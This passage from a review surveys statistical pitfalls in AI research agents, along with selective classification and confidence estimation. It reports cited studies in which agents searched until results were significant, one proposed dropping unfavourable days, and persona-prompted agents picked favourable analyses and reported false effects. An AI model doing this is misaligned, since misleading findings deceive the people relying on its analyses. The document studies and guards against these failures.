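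Testing the same experiment repeatedly as data accumulate causes a similar problem, and reporting a result as inconclusive can encourage it. An agent that finds nothing significant, doubles the sample and tests all the data again has about an 8% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance is about 14%. The agent can avoid this by planning its tests in advance and using a stricter significance threshold for each (about 0.03 for two tests).

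Agents make this kind of searching easy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, points out that typical systems calculate *p*-values automatically but keep no record of the comparisons they discarded. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a company's account of experiments much like the email one, describes an agent that in some sessions suggested removing days with unfavorable results. The company now audits completed sessions for such suggestions, and for signs that the agent kept searching across metrics or time periods until something was significant.

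*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request invites a search for significant results, so these figures don't measure how often an agent with a fixed question would report a false effect. They are still relevant because people do ask agents to find something interesting in a dataset.

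Some of the agents corrected their *p*-values for multiple testing, but this didn't solve the problem. A correction has to account for every test the agent might have run, and these agents decided which tests to count after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction to an agent's reported *p*-value that requires rerunning the agent. They reset the agent, give it random subsamples of the data, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also run the original analysis code on each subsample to see whether the result looks at least as favorable as the one the agent reported. If the agent chooses that analysis more often when its result looks favorable, the reported *p*-value is too low.

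When GPT-6-Luna analyzed data about immigration and support for welfare, it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. Suppose an analysis chosen this way has a *p*-value of 0.03. If there were no effect, a fixed analysis would produce a value that low 3% of the time. Because the agent is 2.42 times as likely to report the analysis when that happens, about 7% of the results it reports from that analysis would have a value that low, so the corrected *p*-value is 0.07.

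In simulations, this brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. But it requires many extra runs, and it can't correct for a person who keeps changing the prompt until the agent finds something.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Even an agent that tests a single hypothesis has to decide whom to exclude, what to adjust for and which model to fit. Human researchers often disagree on these choices. In a 2018 project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

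Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of project with AI agents. They used the soccer data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and survey data on whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. All agents working on a dataset got the same hypothesis and quantity to estimate, which removes one common source of disagreement. The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent's prompt gave it one of five personas, ranging from a skeptic who expected the hypothesis to be false to an analyst told to find the strongest possible evidence for it.

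A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious flaws. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Among the approved runs, estimates for the TV-news question still ranged from negative to positive, and on all three datasets, conclusions about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis often differed.

The persona made a large difference. The share of approved runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the skeptic and the most determined advocate by 34 percentage points on the TV-news data and 66 points on the programming trial. Averaged over the four models, the largest gap was 47 points, so a randomly chosen skeptic run and a randomly chosen advocate run would have different conclusions at least 47% of the time.

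The choices behind these gaps looked fairly ordinary. In the programming trial, advocates more often removed outliers. On the soccer data, skeptics more often accounted for the same player appearing many times, an adjustment that widens the interval.

But these gaps overstate the problem for two reasons. The advocates had instructions to search exhaustively for support and to skip corrections for multiple testing, which few users would ask for so openly. The agents also had only two verdicts to choose from, and "not supported" included inconclusive evidence. Two agents with almost identical intervals, one just above zero and one just including it, would therefore count as disagreeing. If the agents could have chosen "inconclusive", some of these conflicts would have been much milder disagreements between a weak conclusion and an inconclusive report.

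The auditor caught some of the bias. It rejected more than half of the advocates' runs, compared with under a quarter of those with the other three personas, and this narrowed the gap in *p*-values between personas.

An agent's persona can affect its results even when the agent isn't told to look for supporting evidence. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a belief about the answer but told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The gap between agents with opposite beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for welfare was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposite views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents got nearly identical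 results in the first round, then drifted apart because they kept exploring the choices that suited their beliefs and finally picked a favorable result.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, seem to contradict this. They told two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and neither agent's average estimate changed. But they averaged the estimates from all the statistical models an agent ran, while Miao and colleagues looked mainly at the one each agent chose to report. Much of the bias from that choice would not show up in the average.

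Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that fit the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20, though its estimates barely changed. Codex went only from 3 to 5. Under this instruction, Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 8 of its 20 plans, down from 11, and quoted such a rule in only 2 of its 20 conclusions, down from 10. Of its 12 runs without a rule in the plan, at least 10 ended in support, compared with 2 of 9 under the neutral prompt. Writing down the rule for each verdict before fitting any model would make such a shift in verdicts easier to spot.

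The choice of model can also affect how the analysis is done. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about the stock market. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet chose one family of measures and every agent running on Claude Opus chose another. Running one model many times can therefore make a result look more robust than it is. All 150 agents also fitted the same kind of trend line, while 58% of human teams on a similar task had used an approach that no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this.

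Agents agree more after reading each other's work, but they can still be wrong. After Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates within the measures they converged on shrank by 80% to 99%. For trading volume, most agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and most that had used shares switched to dollars. The agents were mostly copying, so their agreement afterwards added little evidence.

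### When disagreement should make the verdict inconclusive

Suppose the company had let its sales staff decide who got a reminder. An agent would have to adjust for differences between the customers, and two reasonable methods might give intervals of 2.5 to 4.5 points and −0.5 to 1.5 points. On its own, the first would be a supported conclusion and the second a null result. If the agent has no good reason to prefer one method, it should report the analysis as inconclusive.

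This applies only when the analyses estimate the same quantity, each could be justified before seeing its result, and their results would lead the reader to different decisions.

With random assignment, two analyses often disagree because one of them is worse. In the null result, 408 of the 4,000 customers who were due a reminder responded. Suppose 600 of the reminders bounced, none of those 600 customers responded, and an agent drops them as routine data cleaning. The response rate rises to 12%, and the interval becomes 0.6 to 3.4 points. But the group without reminders contains about as many dead addresses, and the agent left those in. The new result is therefore an error and gives the company no reason to call the original null result inconclusive.

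The main objection to counting disagreement between analyses as uncertainty is that an agent could make any finding look doubtful by adding enough bad analyses. Balaji and colleagues cite an argument by Del Giudice and Gangestad that most collections of alternative analyses include no justification for the alternatives chosen.

Gao and Xiao deal with this by having one agent list the possible choices and another rate them before either has seen a result. Across ten published papers, the second agent rated 952 choices valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three of the papers, the main choice was one the agent had rated invalid. The remaining analyses still disagreed after the bad ones were excluded, though much of the disagreement was about strength rather than direction. For one paper, 95% of the valid analyses agreed with the published direction but only 3% were also statistically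 significant, which is a reason to weaken the paper's conclusion rather than reverse it.

People also disagree about which analyses are bad. When Miao and colleagues asked reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics to look for major errors, their agreement was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An agent with a preferred answer could exploit this disagreement. Bertran and colleagues prompted the advocates in their study to leave out unfavorable alternatives that were "methodologically inferior". So the reason for excluding an analysis should not depend on its result, and ideally a different agent or a person should decide.

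Sometimes analyses disagree because they answer different questions. Gao and Xiao's agents found that trading volume rose by 6.1% a year when they measured it in dollars and fell by 4.6% when they measured it in shares. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. Both findings can be true, since the price of a share can rise while fewer shares change hands. An AI system should report both instead of calling the analysis inconclusive.

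If valid analyses of the same question still disagree, as in the example with the sales staff, the inconclusive report should say so. Otherwise the company may assume that it needs data on more customers. That would narrow both intervals without bringing them together, so the company needs a randomised experiment or a good reason to trust one of the methods. Disagreement between analyses can create more uncertainty than confidence intervals measure. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, and the middle 95% of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's own confidence interval.

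An agent should not settle such a disagreement by a vote. Of those 4,392 analyses, 71% gave a negative estimate, but this does not make a negative effect 71% likely, because the share depends on which choices the agents happened to explore. Miao and colleagues instead use the collection to check whether a reported result is typical. Their *m*-value is roughly the share of acceptable analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one. One human team reported a negative effect 12.2 standard errors from zero, which looks overwhelming, but its *m*-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 3% of acceptable analyses gave a result at least that extreme.

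## Deciding when a claim is worth making

A claim here means any conclusion that could be wrong, including a null result. Suppose an agent finishes an analysis and its favoured answer has an 85% chance of being right. Whether the agent should state that answer as a conclusion depends on how much harm a wrong claim would do compared with an inconclusive report. Selective classification, a branch of machine learning that studies systems that can abstain, turns this comparison into a threshold.

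### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier combines a predictor *f*, which produces an answer *f*(*x*) for every case *x*, with a selection function *g*. The value of *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system gives its answer and 0 if it abstains. In most systems, *g* just compares a confidence score with a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measure performance with two numbers, which for *n* cases are:

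- coverage = Σ*g*(*x*) / *n*, the share of cases that the system answers
- selective risk = Σ[*g*(*x*) × error(*x*)] / Σ*g*(*x*), the share of those answers that are wrong

Here error(*x*) is 1 if *f*(*x*) is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose an agent has run 100 analyses and the correct answers are now known. The analyses fall into five groups of 20, and the agent gave every analysis in a group the same confidence score. The table shows what happens as the agent makes claims from more of the analyses, starting with the group it is most confident in. The last column uses penalties that the next part explains.

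| Analyses claimed (also coverage in %) | Wrong in the group just added | Wrong claims in total | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 200 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 160 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 130 |
| 60 | 3 | 4 | 6.7% | 120 |
| 80 | 6 | 10 | 12.5% | 140 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 200 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It rises here because most of the agent's errors are among the answers with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores were random, selective risk would be about 20% at every coverage, and abstaining would only reduce the number of answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's networks, which sorted small photographs into ten categories, had a steep curve. They got 6.8% wrong when they answered everything, 2.4% at 90% coverage and 0.3% at 70%.

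### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong claim carries a loss of 10, an inconclusive report a loss of 2, and a right claim no loss. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is right (this is not a *p*-value). The expected loss is then 10(1 − *p*) for making the claim and 2 for reporting the analysis as inconclusive. The agent should make the claim when 10(1 − *p*) < 2, that is, when *p* is above 0.8.

This is Chow's rule, which grew out of work in the 1950s on machines that recognise printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) presents it as the best possible way to trade errors against rejections. In the table, the agent's claims are right 85% of the time in the group ranked 41 to 60 and 70% of the time in the next group. Under the rule, the agent therefore stops after 60 claims, where the total penalty is lowest. The total penalty is 200 whether the agent claims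 everything or nothing.

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong claim is relative to an inconclusive report. If a wrong claim is *k* times as bad, the threshold is 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.5 when *k* is 2, 0.8 when *k* is 5 and 0.98 when *k* is 50.

The agent needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold, but it doesn't need an exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Getting a usable *p* from an agent is also a hard problem.

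Opposite claims can need different thresholds. Suppose a company would lose 4 units of value by wrongly concluding that reminder emails work, because it would annoy a few customers, but 20 by wrongly concluding that they don't, because it would drop a profitable idea. It would lose 2 if the report were inconclusive. The agent should then claim that the emails work if this is more than 50% likely, but claim that they don't only if that is more than 90% likely.

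### Setting the threshold without prices

Chow's rule requires both costs in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this can be difficult when the costs come in different physical units. A hospital, for instance, would struggle to express a missed diagnosis in hours of a doctor's time. An analyst who can't express both costs in the same unit can instead set a limit on either selective risk or coverage and optimize the other.

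The bounded-risk approach (Franc and colleagues call it "bounded-improvement") is to set a maximum selective risk and answer as many questions as possible without exceeding it. This suits someone who has to meet a fixed standard, such as a database editor who has promised 95% accuracy. In the example, a 5% limit lets the agent make claims from the top 40 analyses and a random half of the next 20, with an expected 2.5 errors among 50 claims. Guaranteeing that limit for future analyses takes further statistical work.

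A limit on selective risk, the error rate among the claims an agent chooses to make, applies only to the average, so individual claims can be much less reliable. If an agent's claims are 95% accurate overall but the last ten it added each have a 15% chance of being wrong, a reader who looks up one of those ten faces three times the risk of error that "95% accurate" suggests. The more reliable an agent's strongest claims are, the more weak ones it can add without exceeding the limit.

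The bounded-coverage approach sets the share of questions that the agent must answer and minimises the errors in those answers. It suits a team with a limited capacity for follow-up. If staff can re-examine 30 of every 100 analyses, the agent has to make claims about the other 70, and about 7 of those claims will be wrong. But the agent must still make 70 claims when a batch is unusually difficult. Coverage can also miss its target on new data. When Geifman and El-Yaniv used training images to choose a confidence threshold for 75% coverage, the network answered only 64% of new images. Setting the threshold on a separate set of images, which don't need labels, fixes this.

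Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy has the same form under all three approaches. The system ranks cases by their expected penalty for error, answers those below some threshold, and if necessary chooses at random among cases exactly at the threshold. A limit on risk or coverage therefore implies a penalty for an inconclusive report, even if nobody has stated one. If the penalty for a wrong claim is 10, the 5% risk limit in the example implies a penalty of 1.5 for an inconclusive report, and the 70% coverage target implies a penalty of 3. An analyst can calculate this implied penalty and judge whether it seems reasonable.

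### Adding weak conclusions

Chow's rule has only two options, but an agent can also state a weak conclusion. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a weak claim carries a loss of 4 if it is wrong, because readers rely on it less than on a firm claim, and a loss of 1 if it is right, because they hesitate or pay for confirmation.

| Verdict | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
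| Strong claim | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*p* |
| Weak claim | 1 | 4 | 4 − 3*p* |
| Inconclusive report | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A weak claim is better than an inconclusive report when 4 − 3*p* < 2, or *p* is above 0.67. A strong claim is better than a weak one when 10 − 10*p* < 4 − 3*p*, or *p* is above 0.86. Between those values, the agent should state a weak conclusion. Without that option, it would have reported the analyses with *p* below 0.8 as inconclusive and made strong claims from those with *p* between 0.8 and 0.86. Adding the weak option therefore makes an agent more careful about strong claims and more willing to report a tendency.

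The benefit of allowing weak claims is fairly small, though. Among the 100 analyses, the agent would make 40 strong claims and 40 weak ones and report 20 as inconclusive, for a total penalty of 117 instead of 120. Even at *p* = 0.8, where a weak claim helps most, its penalty is 1.6, compared with 2 for either of the other verdicts.

That benefit also depends on what readers do. Suppose the company pays for a confirming study, so the loss from a correct weak claim is still 1, but other people repeat the claim without its hedge, so the loss from a wrong one is 7. A weak claim is then better than an inconclusive report only when *p* is above 0.83, and better than a strong claim only when *p* is below 0.75. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so the agent should never make a weak claim in this case.

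With the other losses unchanged, weak claims are useful only if the loss from a wrong one is less than 6. The hedge therefore has to prevent more than 40% of the harm that a wrong strong claim would do. An agent can't assume that adding "may" or "suggests" achieves this. If every reader ignored the hedge, a weak claim would have the same losses as a strong one.

When the evidence is too weak for a specific conclusion, a system can still make a more limited claim with confidence. *Set-valued classification* (2021) describes systems that may name several possible answers, and treats those that can only give one answer or abstain as a special case. *Classification Under Partial Reject Options* (2022) applies a similar idea to data on birds, where a system can rule out some species without choosing among the rest. "One of these two species" may be almost certain even when neither species is more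 than 60% likely. Readers are also less likely to overlook this limit than a hedge, because the sentence doesn't contain the stronger claim.

### Who sets the costs

The person who will use the answer should set the costs before anyone sees the result, just as they should set the smallest effect that matters. An analysis with *p* = 0.7 is inconclusive if an inconclusive report costs 2, but the agent could turn it into a claim by raising that cost to 4 after seeing the result.

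That person may still choose a threshold that is bad for everyone else. A company that considers only its own losses, and not the harm a wrong claim does to others, will set the threshold too low.

How bad a mistake is compared with an inconclusive report also varies between readers, as Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECUASn*. With *p* = 0.85, one reader may have good reason to act, while another, for whom a mistake is 20 times as bad as an inconclusive report, needs 0.95. A single verdict can't suit both, so the agent can report *p* alongside its verdict and name the threshold it used, so that each reader can apply their own.

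Rough estimates of the losses are often enough. If the loss is 2 for an inconclusive report and between 5 and 20 for a wrong claim, the threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Wherever it falls in that range, an analysis with *p* = 0.95 is worth claiming and one with *p* = 0.5 should be reported as inconclusive. The company needs more precise estimates only for analyses with *p* between 0.6 and 0.9.

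Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tried to estimate how serious an error would be on each of 15,000 questions. Language models repeatedly compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the worst and the mildest consequences. On 1,500 of the questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on the judgments of 25 people. So models can roughly sort questions by seriousness, but this is weak support for letting an agent set the exact threshold for a particular decision.

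In one evaluation, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* and an unnecessary refusal loses *C*. A system should therefore answer when *p*, its probability of being right, is at least (*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*). With *C* = 2, the threshold is 0.4 when a wrong answer loses 4 points and 0.86 when it loses 20. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but Gemini had the better overall score (0.82 against 0.73, where 1 is best). Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for Sol.

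Half of the questions in this benchmark should be refused, which favors cautious models more than many real workloads would. The ranking of the 20 models barely changed as the penalty for an unnecessary refusal varied from 0.5 to 4, but it changed substantially at penalties of 16 and above.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Telling a language model how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention may not be enough to make it follow Chow's rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions and found that abstention depended much more on the prompt's wording than on the confidence threshold it stated. When the prompt asked for a 75% threshold, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold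 from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

Some decisions were also inconsistent. If a model follows the rule and its confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold, it can't decline a question at a 50% threshold but answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, one model was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites an earlier experiment in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than if they had never answered. But in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 frontier models almost never abstained, even when the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100.

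Part of the difficulty is that an incentive does not give a model knowledge of how likely it is to be right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. But models also fail to use what they know. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) applied the best threshold to models' stated confidence afterwards, which improved their scores significantly.

So it is safer to have the agent report its confidence and have separate code compare that number with the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more claims, but it can't correct a bad confidence score. When Moon adjusted the scores using one set of questions and applied the same adjustment to another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than giving the models the "I abstain" instruction.

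### When the agent could collect more data

Chow's rule treats an inconclusive report as final, but an agent can often run another experiment before reporting. Suppose *p* = 0.7, so an inconclusive report is the best verdict for now, with a loss of 2. Suppose also that a follow-up study would point to the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer is right, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the original analysis.

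The follow-up has a 66% chance of agreeing with the original answer, which would raise *p* to 0.95 and justify a claim. If it disagrees, the opposite answer becomes 79% likely, which is just short of the threshold, so the analysis stays inconclusive. The average loss over both outcomes is about 1, so the follow-up is worth doing if running it adds less than about 1 to that loss.

If *p* were already 0.99, the same study would have no value, because even a contrary result would leave the original answer 92% likely and the agent would still claim it. More data are worth collecting only when some possible result would change the verdict.

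More data of the same kind won't help if nobody recorded an important variable, as in the irrigation example. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes another such case, in which the method is too simple for the real pattern, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. In that case, the agent should look for a better method instead of a larger sample.

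Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish these ambiguous cases from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the system's training data. A high confidence score can't be trusted in a novel case, because nobody has checked how often the system is right about such data. An agent analysing an unfamiliar kind of data may therefore need to abstain even when its stated *p* is above the threshold.

### Questions with no single right answer

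The theory assumes that every claim is either right or wrong, but a claim that answers a loosely worded question may be neither. In Gao and Xiao's stock market example, "trading volume rose" has no probability of being right until someone decides whether to measure volume in dollars or shares. Before estimating *p*, the agent should therefore write down what would make its claim right.

Disputed answers also distort tests of selective classifiers. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) looked at the photographs that two methods got wrong with the highest confidence and found that many were ambiguous or incorrectly labelled. The test counted these as the methods' worst errors, though some of the answers may have been reasonable.

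### Low risk from easy questions

An agent can have a low selective risk just by making few claims. In the table, an agent that claims only its top 20 analyses makes no errors, while one that claims 60 is wrong in 6.7% of them. The first agent has the lower selective risk but the higher total cost, 160 compared with 120.

The choice of test questions also affects these scores. If a tester adds 100 trivial analyses that the agent always claims and gets right, its coverage rises from 60% to 80% and its selective risk falls from 6.7% to 2.5%, though the agent has not improved. Testers should therefore report coverage alongside selective risk, and give both separately for easy and hard questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention in scientific reasoning, reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, so that a system can't look good just by answering less.

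Geifman and El-Yaniv defend a form of specialisation with a story about two students whose exam has ten questions, one for each course topic, and lets them answer any five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob has to study all ten. Alice's plan is sensible if any five answers will do. But people usually ask a research agent questions because they need those particular answers, and the hard ones may be why they wanted help.

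Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* that abstaining can reduce errors only for the majority groups in the data. An agent analysing medical records could have a low selective risk overall and still often be wrong about patients from a small group.

### Flaws in the usual summary scores

Developers often want to summarize the whole risk-coverage curve in one number, to compare systems before anyone has chosen a threshold. They usually use the area under the curve (AURC), which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still describes as popular. Franc and colleagues explain that AURC equals the average selective risk if someone picks the coverage at random, with 1% coverage as likely as 90%.

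Traub and colleagues show that AURC puts too much weight on a few confident errors. If the top-ranked of 100 analyses is wrong, selective risk is 100% when the agent makes one claim and at least 50% when it makes two. This one error adds as much to AURC as seven errors around rank 50. An agent with six errors in the middle of its list would therefore get a better AURC than an agent whose only error is at the top, even though the first agent makes more wrong claims once both claim more than about half of their analyses. In one of Traub and colleagues' comparisons, a method that was more accurate and ranked its errors better got the worse AURC.

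Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong claims by the number of all cases instead of only the claimed ones. The area under the resulting curve, called AUGRC, is the share of all cases that are wrong claims, averaged over every level of coverage. For the 100 analyses it is 5%. It would be 10% if the confidence score were random and 2% if the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives weights under which an error at rank 1 counts only about twice as much as one at rank 50. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

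If the costs are known, neither area is needed. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends calculating the expected cost of the decisions the system will make at its fixed threshold. The last column of the table shows this expected cost.

Estienne and colleagues object that AURC ignores whether confidence scores are realistic probabilities, because it depends only on their order. The same is true of AUGRC. Suppose the agent states 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 85% confidence for its five groups, but the shares of correct claims are 100%, 95%, 85%, 70% and 50%. Both areas are the same as if the agent had stated the correct shares, but a reader who applies the 0.8 threshold will accept all 100 claims and incur a total loss of 200 instead of 120.

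Their alternative, ECUAS, assumes that readers act on the stated confidence and averages the resulting loss over many possible penalties for abstaining. An agent that overstates its confidence therefore scores worse, and developers can make the scoring harsher where accepting a wrong answer would be dangerous. Traub and colleagues object to mixing the two qualities, because a system can rank its answers well and still state the wrong probabilities. Their objection is fair when a developer can set the threshold using past analyses with known answers, since a good ranking is then enough. But readers who have only the agent's stated confidence need it to be realistic, so ECUAS is the better test for them.

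## Getting a usable confidence score from the agent

Chow's rule requires *p*, the probability that a claim is right. The agent or something that checks its work has to estimate *p*, and every method of doing so can fail badly.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose an agent draws 20 conclusions. It states 99% confidence in ten of them, and nine of those are right. It states 90% confidence in the other ten, and five of those are right. Both scores are too high, but they rank the conclusions well, because the ones with the higher score are right much more often.

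A reader who applies a threshold of 0.8 will accept all 20 conclusions, including six wrong ones. A reader who knows the agent's record can correct for this by treating its 99% as 90% and its 90% as 50%. Only the ten conclusions reported at 99% then pass, and one of them is wrong. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a wrong claim and 2 for an inconclusive report, the total penalty falls from 60 to 30.

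This correction can't help if the score doesn't rank the conclusions, as when an agent states 70%, its overall success rate, for all 20.

Researchers often measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The first agent has an AUROC of 0.74, and the agent that always states 70% has an AUROC of 0.5.

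### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a developer with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to give its answer. This takes no extra runs, but developers can't get the probabilities from many commercial models.

Token probabilities measure how predictable each word is from the text before it. By the time a research agent writes "reminders raised the response rate by 3 points", that figure is already in its notes and code output, so the sentence is almost certain to appear even if the code dropped half of the customers by mistake. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) argue that methods designed for single answers suit agents poorly, because errors build up over many steps and outside tools add uncertainty. They collect confidence signals from the whole run and train a small model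 to combine them.

Reasoning before answering can reverse what a token probability means. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a formula that uses six signals to predict whether an answer is correct. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. A higher probability for the answer token counted in favor of the answer when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. The larger Qwen3-32B did not show this reversal, so a developer has to check the signal on the exact model and settings they plan to use.

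### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the agent how confident it is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues did this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). The stated confidence had a very good AUROC, 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, although these scores rest on fewer than ten errors per model. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model running on users' own devices that did far worse. It stated about 99% confidence on average, and its AUROC on factual questions was 0.53, barely better than chance.

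The wording of the request also affects the confidence score. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A developer should therefore use the same prompt when choosing the threshold and when applying it.

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model about. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks. In most settings, asking a model about the effort a task needed or its ability to do the task predicted failure at least as well as asking for its confidence.

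### Agreement between repeated runs

You can also run the agent several times and use the share of runs that reach the same conclusion as the confidence score. This measures how stable the conclusion is and exposes mistakes that vary from run to run. For the device model that always sounded certain, agreement among five samples separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did.

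Agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right when the runs could share a mistake. Suppose a survey file marks customers who haven't replied yet with the same code as customers who refused. Ten runs that all misread this code will report the same wrong response rate. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, and counts one when a model's original answer and 15 further samples are all wrong in the same way.

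Models often repeat the same wrong answer when sampled again. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek repeated its original answer in all three extra samples for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

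GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't reason at length before answering, but reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, on five question sets. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 8B model on one set of math problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and agreement still separated right from wrong answers well on those math problems (AUROC 0.92). So agreement is useful evidence, but even unanimous runs don't justify 100% confidence.

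Combining signals doesn't reliably help either. Althoubi's six-signal formula ranked answers no better than agreement alone on question sets it wasn't fitted to.

### A separate checking model

A developer can also have a second agent review the finished work and estimate the probability that it is right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks, using a reviewer that ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the code. The researchers also asked for a forecast before any work began.

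| Model | Tasks solved | Reviewer's average estimate | Reviewer's AUROC | AUROC of forecast before work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The reviewers were far too confident and ranked the work only slightly better than chance. The early forecasts were a little more accurate at ranking it for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that reviewers were reassured by plausible-looking code. A tidy analysis with a clean chart could have the same effect.

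Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. In one case, a small fix failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs had noticed that a later step would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

For GPT, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by statistically rescaling the estimates from the ordinary reviews, which cut the gap to 1 point. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so they were still poor at separating good work from bad.

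Agreement between models from different companies was not a reliable sign that they were right. Before any work began, the three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. These models are now about a year old, and the reviewers could read the code but not run it. A current model that can rerun an analysis would have much better evidence to judge by.

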